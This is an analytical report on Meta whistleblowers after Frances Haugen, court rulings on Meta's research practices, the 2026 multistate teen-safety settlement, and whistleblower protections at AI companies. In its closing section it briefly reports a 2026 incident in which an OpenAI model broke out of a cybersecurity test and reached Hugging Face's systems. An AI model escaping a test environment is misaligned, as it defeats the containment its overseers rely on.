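Meta rejected the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the whistleblowers had stitched examples together to fit "a predetermined and false narrative" and that there had never been a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Her colleague Andy Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The company also denied that its lawyers edited results, and said privacy law required it to delete information about young children collected without a parent's verified consent.

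Sattizahn says the studies avoided the most important questions, and counting them doesn't show whether they did. The total of 180, about one a week, is good evidence that Meta did not stop this research altogether, but he did not claim it had. He also says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the studies themselves.

The dispute over the German interviews is harder to judge. Sattizahn replies that the team did not interview the child or record anything that could identify him, and that his mother had consented. If so, Meta's explanation looks weak, but European law defines personal data broadly, and an interview in a family's home could identify a child even if nobody wrote down his name. A cautious lawyer might have ordered the deletion for that reason alone. Privacy law would not explain why Meta removed questions about emotional harm from a user survey.

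The two sides contradict each other on whether lawyers edited results. Sattizahn says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed and edited every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. His account calls for caution because he had lost his job over these disputes, but several colleagues swore to similar experiences, and some of them still worked at Meta.

The timing of the rules is good evidence that they were linked to Haugen's disclosures. A company might well have restricted access after any large leak, but these rules also covered the choice of subject and the wording of findings. Meta's motive is less certain. It may have wanted to conceal harm, or to stop weak findings from reaching the public without their caveats. It had some reason to worry about missing caveats, because people had quoted the Instagram surveys loosely.

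### What the court documents add

Some of the best evidence comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. The company wanted to withhold four documents as confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled against Meta in October 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable at their stage of development, because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give executives about harmful content teenagers saw. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure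 its liability, but she did not decide whether it had.

Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two California courts later reviewed the same documents and sided with Meta, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta. The federal court found no evidence of destruction, since the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its research and how to describe it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

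The D.C. Court of Appeals declined in July 2026 to overturn Williams's order because she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). That is a narrow ground and does not mean that the California judges were wrong.

The judges disagreed about secrecy and possible misconduct, but none of their rulings contradicts the point that lawyers influenced what researchers studied and wrote. The Chamber argued that this was routine, because lawyers often warn staff against presenting one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. That is sensible advice about loose wording, but it does not justify advice to remove a finding because an investigator might use it.

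The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, and the lawyers in them were worried about lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. They did not cite leaks as the reason. But Haugen's evidence contributed to those lawsuits. Pascual writes that it helped many parents "connect the dots" before thousands of families sued. The disclosures therefore probably led the company to tighten control over research twice, first through new rules in 2021 and then in response to the litigation.

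### What later insiders tried first

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual advances there. He worked on a survey in which about one in eight users under 16 said they had received such advances in the previous week. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed his concerns and findings to Zuckerberg and other executives.

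Béjar wanted Instagram to ask teenagers regularly about their experiences and give them an easy way to report unwanted sexual advances. Much of what upset them broke no rule, so the company's figures on rule-breaking posts did not include it. Béjar sent his data to Zuckerberg, who could have acted on it, but told senators in November 2023 that Zuckerberg had never replied. Meta's later restrictions on research cannot explain that silence, because Béjar already had the data.

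Béjar repeated his criticisms to a jury in Oakland in August 2026, in a case brought by state attorneys general. He described a culture that put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026) and said Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (ABC News, *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids*, 2026). Meta settled with 29 states that month.

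Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, also went to Zuckerberg. Baig alleged in a lawsuit that attackers were taking over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022 and that as many as 400,000 users a day were getting locked out by 2024 (Schneier, *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, 2025). He says he warned his superiors about this and about outsiders harvesting users' data. He then complained to the SEC and told Zuckerberg he had. Meta dismissed him less than two months later, in February 2025, citing poor performance (Bloomberg Government, *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, 2025).

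Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the case but allowed him to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of fraud. The ruling did not decide whether his warnings were right, but it suggests that an engineer may have little protection after reporting a danger to users as a security problem rather than as a wrong to investors. Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. Meta argues that he still has not shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected complaints, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

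Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, left in 2017, before Haugen's disclosures. In her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), she describes arguing internally against the company's plans for China and reporting harassment by a senior executive. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time found her harassment claims misleading and unfounded. Her memoir contains little about safety work after Haugen, but Meta's response to it showed current staff the consequences they might face for criticising the company publicly.

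Days after Wynn-Williams's book was published, Meta obtained an order from a private arbitrator that stopped her promoting it or disparaging the company. She still testified to the Senate in April 2025, and in June 2026 she sued to have the order declared invalid. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) accuses Meta of seeking "untold millions of dollars" from her in the arbitration. Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payment, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. By contrast, Facebook never sued Haugen, and Sophie Zhang turned down her severance payment.

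A voluntary agreement is a fair reason to hold someone to its terms, but it can also keep important information from the public. Wynn-Williams's lawyers allege that Meta has monitored her public appearances, including ones unrelated to the book. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Wynn-Williams wrote that she was scared and had begun to censor herself. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta that summer to respond to allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

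In these cases, neither seniority nor direct access to Zuckerberg was enough to get problems fixed. Béjar and Baig both brought him figures, and Sattizahn had data from Meta's own users. The cases cannot show how often raising problems internally failed after 2021, because someone who persuaded a manager to fix a problem had no reason to testify about it.

### Do leaks teach companies not to look?

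Zuckerberg argued against disclosure in a note to staff after Haugen's Senate testimony. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he warned that if companies are attacked for studying their effects on the world, they will conclude that "it's safer not to look at all". He added that other companies seemed to have concluded this already.

The argument is strong because most of this research was voluntary. If a rival had never studied body image among girls, the *Journal* had no slides from it to publish. If leaks hurt only the companies that investigate, their lawyers will advise them to investigate less, and users will lose the improvements that research makes possible. For example, Facebook might never have known it had a problem to correct without its data scientists' work on angry reactions.

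What happened at Meta supports part of this prediction. If Sattizahn is right, the company removed questions about emotional harm because it did not want to know the answers. At the 2025 hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, one senator complained that Meta had responded to Haugen by taking steps to establish "plausible deniability".

The usual reply is that research protects nobody if the company does not use it. For example, Sattizahn's earlier study of Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods, was kept secret, but that did not help the users affected. He found that 9 per cent of users had a negative experience in a month, or about 90 million people if Marketplace had a billion shoppers. He says product teams nevertheless rejected a proposal to stop strangers messaging people with a single click because they feared that engagement would fall.

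Facebook did sometimes make modest improvements based on what its researchers found, so the reply goes too far if it treats all internal research as unused. Restrictions on research put those improvements at risk. Disclosure, however, can create outside pressure for the expensive changes that staff could not win. A potential whistleblower has to weigh that risk against that pressure, and the balance depends on how much the company was doing with its research. If a company regularly acts on bad findings, a leak could do more harm than good.

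Besides the risk of leaks, companies have a legal reason to avoid knowledge, and they had it long before Haugen. The main US law on children's online privacy applies to general-audience services when they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13, which discourages them from asking. The documents submitted by the VR researchers included evidence from 2017 that young children were getting around Meta's age limits. According to the senators' letter, lawyers who refused research proposals cited the wish to avoid actual knowledge of children on the platform.

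Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents, made public in October 2026, in which Meta rejected internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. Meta also set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist whom Instagram staff had briefed in 2020. Targeting an outside critic suggests that Meta was concerned about more than another leak.

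If companies are safer not studying their effects only because research is voluntary, a law requiring every large platform to do so would remove much of that advantage. Haugen favoured legal duties of this kind. Until they exist and regulators enforce them, the incentive Zuckerberg warned about is real, although he was the person best placed to resist it at Meta. In the same note, he promised that the company would do and publish more research.

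Meta's restrictions did not stop researchers from finding evidence of harm, and the six whistleblowers still gave Congress thousands of pages. The restrictions may have done more damage to the ordinary cooperation that had let other teams use Haugen's work on user communities. Sattizahn says that after 2021 the closed groups made it nearly impossible for teams to share data and coordinate like this.

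## 2021 to 2026: what legislatures, regulators and courts did with the disclosures

Haugen went outside Facebook because she thought governments could force changes that its staff had failed to win. Legislatures and courts took many actions on social media over the next five years, but some had begun before she came forward and some had other causes. Her link to a result is direct if officials or lawyers acted on her evidence and would probably not have acted then without it. It is contributory if her evidence strengthened an effort that already existed or had several causes. Results that meet neither test only followed her disclosures in time.

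### The SEC and the shareholders

Haugen's ten SEC complaints were her most direct appeal to a regulator. By December 2026, no public enforcement action based on any of them was known. The SEC investigates in private and can drop a matter without explaining why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected her lawyers' theory or never tested it.

Some shareholders made a similar argument in court. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of the state's public pension fund, alleging that the company had misled investors about the harm its products did and that investors had lost more than $100 billion when the truth came out. The disclosures led directly to the suit, but no verdict or payment in it is publicly known.

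In a better-known case unrelated to Haugen, shareholders sued over violations of users' privacy. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders settled in July 2025 without disclosing the terms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives the amount as $190 million and links the case to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data before the 2016 election.

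### European and British law

The European Union's main law on platforms, the Digital Services Act, was also under way before Haugen spoke. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, while she was still at Facebook. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The original proposal included versions of all four requirements.

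Haugen testified to a European Parliament committee in November 2021, and negotiators agreed on the final text of the Digital Services Act the following April. Her documents gave the law's supporters concrete examples of the risks it was meant to address. Her contribution was fairly modest, since the main provisions did not depend on her.

The Commission has since used the Act against Meta. In April 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep out children under 13. In July it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. Neither set of findings is a final decision, and Meta can contest both. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion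 settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Haugen has also claimed that Europe's whistleblower law followed from her testimony, but the EU adopted its whistleblower directive in October 2019, four months after she joined Facebook and two years before she testified. Member states had until December 2021 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline, so she may have encouraged some of them to hurry.

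Her influence in Britain is easier to trace. The government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, the month she left Facebook, and the parliamentary committee that examined it drew on her evidence in its report that December. The Act became law in October 2023 and requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of material harmful to children. It also lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand internal information and fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

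But in November 2022 the government dropped the planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. Those duties would have most closely addressed Haugen's concerns about misinformation and divisive posts. Her contribution therefore remains mainly in the protections for children, which took effect in July 2025.

### The American bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen in October 2021, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children, such as eating disorders. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it.

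Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that the bill advanced out of committee in March 2026 and then stalled again. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer she interviewed that August, thought it was moving forward, and the campaign group Fairplay said more than three-quarters of senators supported it. Haugen's hearing contributed to the bill, which has not become law despite five years of broad support.

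Some states acted on their own. PPC Land reports that in August 2026, in a dispute over a California law, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The ruling matters because one of the strongest objections to regulating how a platform ranks posts is that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Governments abroad have increasingly turned to age limits instead. Australia bans under-16s from social media, as PPC Land notes, and Britain and France moved towards similar bans in 2026, according to Gioino. Haugen's proposals mostly concerned how platforms rank posts and what they must reveal, and an age ban changes neither for the people who remain on the platforms. Nothing in the record connects these bans to her documents.

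### How the states' case began

The largest legal result began with a group of state attorneys general. Many of them had opposed a version of Instagram for children before the leak, but they opened a national investigation only in November 2021, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). That was two months after *The Wall Street Journal* described the company's research on teenage girls. Ortutay and Chan say the investigation followed newspaper reports that began with the *Journal*'s. The documents probably directly caused the investigation, or at least its timing.

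In October 2023 a large group of states sued Meta together in federal court, and nine attorneys general filed suits in their own states. One main claim was that Meta had broken state consumer-protection laws by designing its platforms to keep young people using them compulsively while misleading the public about the risks. The other was that it had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

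Like Haugen's SEC complaints, the first claim contrasts what Meta told the public with what its staff had found. Consumer law suited this argument better than securities law, because the states had to show only that the company had misled the families who used its products, not that the difference mattered to investors.

Suing over product design and deception also gave the states a way around Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta.

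### The verdicts in Santa Fe and Los Angeles

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, which had sued separately, a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 each. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, which he compared to air pollution, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He also limited accounts held by under-18s to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal.

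The day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one plaintiff $6 million. The sum is trivial for either company, but the case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what many similar claims are worth. Snap and TikTok had settled with the plaintiff before the trial.

Haugen at most contributed to the two verdicts. New Mexico's case relied partly on undercover work by state investigators, who set up accounts posing as children and recorded how adults approached them. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had harmed a particular person, and no internal survey from 2019 could establish that.

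### The trial in Oakland

Meta tried to have the states' federal case decided without a trial. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, finding that the two sides disputed important facts about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), she also ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for notifying parents and obtaining their consent.

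The trial opened on 18 August with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts told Ortutay and Chan that this figure was unlikely, if not impossible. The jury heard from two Meta whistleblowers, including Arturo Béjar, and from a psychologist called by the states.

On 25 August the states showed Francesco Fogu, an Instagram design director, a 2023 presentation he had helped write about responding to regulation. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) quotes one slide: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he did not remember writing it. Adam Mosseri then began testifying and denied hiding information about Instagram's safety. The parties announced a settlement the next morning, so Zuckerberg, whom the states had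 expected to question, did not testify.

### What Meta agreed to do

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land, which describes the agreement in detail, lists these main requirements for users aged 13 to 17:

- **Daily limit.** Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count.
- **Night and school.** Meta must block both apps from midnight to 6am, apart from messaging and settings. It must mute most notifications from 10pm to 7am and during school hours.
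- **Pauses.** The apps must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.
- **Feed.** Teenagers can choose a chronological feed made up only of accounts they follow.
- **Comparison.** Meta must hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- **Age checks.** Meta must estimate every user's age within a year. If it uses commercial software, that software may mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults.

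The Minnesota attorney general calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it. The limit is still much stronger than Meta's earlier supervision tools, which parents had to turn on and few did, because it stays in place unless a parent removes it. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them.

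The agreement requires stricter limits only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules. Teenagers would then get one hour a day on each Meta app and two hours in total, and the night block would run from 10pm to 7am. Otherwise, the time limits last five years. Daily Journal reports that the daily limit will fall to one hour after five years, but that reduction depends on the other companies.

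The terms barely change engagement-based ranking, the main subject of Haugen's criticism. Teenagers keep the personalised feed unless they choose the chronological one. Fairplay told Gioino it was disappointed that recommendation algorithms would stay on by default. Meta must also hide like counts, although its own trial of that change, Project Daisy, had found no effect on overall well-being. The daily limit reduces the time teenagers spend with the ranking system but does not change what it shows them.

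### An auditor with access to internal documents

Some of the terms may give outsiders regular access to the kind of information Haugen had to smuggle out. An independent auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications to check whether Meta is complying, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must prepare a plan to correct it. Other recommendations are not binding. Meta can also withhold material covered by legal privilege, which may matter because its lawyers had become closely involved in research.

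The public will see much less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit founded by former integrity workers, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The auditor must publish a summary of each final report, without confidential material. Meta also announced an independent research foundation and said it would share consenting users' data with it. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement, so the states cannot enforce that promise.

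Another term bars Meta from making false or deceptive claims about its safety features for teenagers. Misleading statements were also the basis of Haugen's complaints to the SEC. A state can enforce the term only if most of the six-office committee agrees and Meta has had 30 days' notice, and the auditor has no role in checking compliance. The term covers only statements made after the agreement took effect.

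### Why the totals and the number of states differ

The payments come to between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. Meta owes about $11.7 billion in guaranteed instalments over ten years and another $5 billion if its rivals accept similar rules and payments. It also owes $75 million for legal costs and $459 million to settle the states' separate claims over Cambridge Analytica, which did not arise from Haugen's disclosures. Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also puts the combined total of the two agreements at about $18 billion.

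Reports on the number of states differ for similar reasons.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | States with claims on trial in Oakland |
| 29 or 33 | States that sued together in federal court, as Ortutay and Chan or The Texas Tribune count them |
| 47 | States in the main settlement |
| 51 | The 47 plus Washington, DC, and three US territories |
| 52 | The 51 plus Texas |

Florida and New Mexico have no settlement with Meta over these claims. New Mexico already had a court order that went further in some respects. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the national agreement lacked his state's ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors and its stronger protection against adults contacting children privately. He still called the deal "real progress".

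Florida had helped lead the original investigation, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement "weak" and said the state would not accept "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. WUSF's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026) reports that the state was going ahead with its own case in October.

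Meta now has a reason not to offer Florida much more than it gave the states that have already settled. If, within two years, it settles with another state before trial on better financial terms, it must raise its payments to the earlier states, up to a limit. Those states would also receive any stricter time limits that Meta granted elsewhere. This protects states that settled early, but it may make Meta more willing to risk another trial.

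### Where the settlement stands

Many announcements on 26 August called the settlement provisional because it needed a judge's approval. Gonzalez Rogers approved it later that day, and it took effect on 27 August. The first payments were due by 26 September. Most of the changes for teenagers will come later. The pauses and the chronological feed are due in late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block by late February 2027. The auditor's first public summary will not appear before the second half of 2027.

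The agreement also leaves hundreds of claims by families and school districts unresolved. The first school district chosen for trial, in Breathitt County, Kentucky, settled with Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok. The next test trial before Gonzalez Rogers is set for February 2027. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to stop the losses from these lawsuits and that the effort "won't work."

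### How much of the evidence came from Haugen

Much of the evidence in the Oakland trial and related cases could not have come from Haugen, who left Facebook in May 2021. Fogu's presentation dated from 2023, and the four documents that Meta tried to withhold from the District of Columbia were from 2022 and 2023. Béjar gave the jury his own account and had collected his own data, and the states could question Meta's executives under oath. The claims about children under 13 also required evidence of what Meta knew about its users' ages, which was not the main subject of Haugen's complaints.

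But much of the states' argument built on what her documents had revealed. In News From The States' report on the settlement, Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, said that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". Before September 2021 the public did not know that such research existed. Lawyers can demand a company's records, but they first need grounds for an investigation and some idea of what to request, and Haugen gave the states both.

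The states might have sued eventually without Haugen's disclosures. Minnesota sued TikTok over similar features in August 2025, although TikTok had not faced a leak on the scale of hers, and a court let the case proceed the following March. But that suit came after the one against Meta, so Minnesota could follow its example. School districts and families have also sued several platforms. The leak probably strengthened the case against Meta and brought it forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

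Haugen contributed to the settlement, but it also depended on attorneys general who pursued the case for nearly five years, documents they obtained from Meta, later insiders who testified, and a judge who let the claims reach a jury.

### A landmark or no accountability?

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison called the agreement the largest Big Tech settlement ever, and the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) ranks it as the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Officials have an interest in praising a deal they negotiated, but its size is a fact, and courts can enforce its terms. Facebook had never given its integrity staff a permanent limit on use as strict as the one the states obtained for teenagers.

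Haugen said in June 2026 that people were worse off than when she leaked the documents. She spoke two months before the settlement, so she could not have been judging the deal. Her statement did follow the verdicts in Santa Fe and Los Angeles, as well as Meta's cuts to safety staff and its decision to end fact-checking in the United States. The verdicts do not refute her, because a court can punish a company for past conduct while its products get worse.

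In October 2026, after the settlement, Carole Cadwalladr, the British journalist known for her reporting on Cambridge Analytica, wrote that no one had been held to account. This is too strong a claim about Meta itself, because two juries had found the company liable and it had agreed to pay at least $12.2 billion. It is much more persuasive about the people who ran the company. None of these judgments requires Zuckerberg or another executive to pay personally, Meta admitted nothing, and the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying in Oakland.

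Meta can also afford the payments more easily than the headlines suggest. The guaranteed instalments are about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that the amount was inadequate. The limits on teenagers' use may eventually cost Meta more than the payments, because they leave it less time to show advertisements.

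Béjar called the agreement "a significant milestone" but warned parents and officials not to treat it as an "all clear" because serious problems remained. The agreement's value will depend on whether teenagers spend less time on the apps and have fewer harmful experiences on them, which nobody can measure until Meta introduces the changes.

### Violence and other subjects the courts left alone

The American cases dealt with only part of what Haugen disclosed. They did not decide whether Facebook's ranking made politics more hostile, whether the company should have kept its break-glass measures, or whether prominent users should have been exempt from its rules. Harm to children was a stronger basis for a lawsuit because states have clear authority to protect children, politicians of both parties support doing so, and COPPA specifically protects them. A claim that ranking had damaged political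 debate would have been far harder to bring under consumer law.

The largest omission is violence in poorer countries, which Haugen calls her main reason for acting. The settlement applies only to users in the states and territories that joined it. Even its rule on harmful content reflects the language gap she described. Meta must have procedures for answering 90 per cent of teenagers' reports within six hours, but only for reports submitted in English or Spanish.

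People affected by violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia have sued over Facebook's alleged role in it. In December 2021, two months after Haugen's Senate testimony, Rohingya refugees from Myanmar filed a claim in California for more than $150 billion, but a federal court dismissed the case before trial. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction to hear a claim that Facebook had promoted posts inciting killings during the war in Ethiopia. No court is known to have decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence in either country.

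## 2024 to 2026: whistleblower channels for employees of AI companies

Haugen's complaints to the SEC relied on what Facebook, a publicly traded company, had told its investors. At the start of 2024, someone with similar evidence about a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, had fewer options. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and no American law specifically covered warnings about AI. People who left OpenAI also risked losing a large part of their wealth if they criticised it.

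### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity. When they left, it asked them to promise never to disparage the company, and its terms allowed it to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, would not sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox described the terms that May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the clause and began releasing former employees from their promises.

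In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish critics through their equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and the freedom to discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

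That last request would cover much of what Haugen did. No leading AI company is known to have accepted it, which isn't surprising, since the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. In return, the signatories agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first.

The following month, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that staff had needed the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and had signed away their right to whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and require it to tell staff about their rights. An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation, and it applies to private companies too. In 2023 the agency had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000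 over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up such awards.

OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, and it published its whistleblower policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if the employee later sued. The SEC has announced no action against the company over the agreements.

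OpenAI removed the most obvious penalty for speaking out mainly because of press coverage, but its staff still had no general legal right to report a danger.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a law. The 2024 letter argued that this left out many of the risks its signatories feared, because they were not yet illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when a government employee makes them.

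Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency, because a weak test environment is not in itself an offence. Koch founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he has an interest in the argument, but this description of the law is fairly uncontroversial.

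The employee could recast the danger as a false statement to investors, as Haugen's lawyers did, but that works only if the company misled investors about something important to them. The complaint would also go to an agency whose staff know company accounts well but have no particular reason to understand tests of AI models.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

The two federal laws that mattered in Haugen's case differ in how they cover private companies. The whistleblower clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it, along with subsidiaries whose finances are included in those companies' accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the SEC, whether or not their employer is listed. Private companies can also defraud the people who buy their shares, so an OpenAI employee can report such fraud to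 the SEC under Dodd-Frank.

Haugen was therefore too pessimistic when she told the British committee that she would have had no such option at a private company. Building a case would have been harder, however, because private companies publish much less for an employee to compare with internal records.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI, as Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* The main gain for its staff is legal protection for internal reports. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an Anthropic employee is now protected as soon as they tell a supervisor that the company is deceiving shareholders. Dodd-Frank does not cover purely internal reports. Sarbanes-Oxley also prevents the company from forcing a retaliation claim into private arbitration. Staff at Google DeepMind already had these rights because its parent company, Alphabet, is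 listed.

Listed companies must also give staff a confidential way to send complaints about accounting to the board's audit committee, though this would be little use to someone worried about a dangerous model. Being able to sell shares on a stock exchange may matter more, because it leaves a company with less power over former employees. OpenAI's exit terms were threatening partly because staff held shares they could not freely sell.

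The listing did not expand the subjects an employee can safely report. An engineer at Anthropic who reports that a model is dangerous without mentioning shareholders could have the same problem as Attaullah Baig, who failed to tie his warnings about WhatsApp's security closely enough to SEC rules or fraud.

Anthropic has also been unusually open with investors about the general dangers of AI. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that its registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. It would be hard to argue that the company hid that possibility, so a complaint would need to concern something more specific, such as one model's test results. A shareholders' case against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica is a useful precedent. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the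 shareholders proceed with a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of data as something that could happen when it already had. By the same reasoning, a company might mislead investors if it warned that a model could help make weapons when its own tests had already shown that it did.

### Laws and bills that deal with AI

| Law or bill | What an employee may report | Who may receive the report | Position in December 2026 |
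|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Securities fraud, some other frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | In force for listed companies |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC | In force for all companies |
| California's SB 53 | Breaches of the Act; for some staff, catastrophic danger | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
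| New York's labour law | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, public bodies | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No whistleblower clause of its own | Not applicable | In force from January 2027 |
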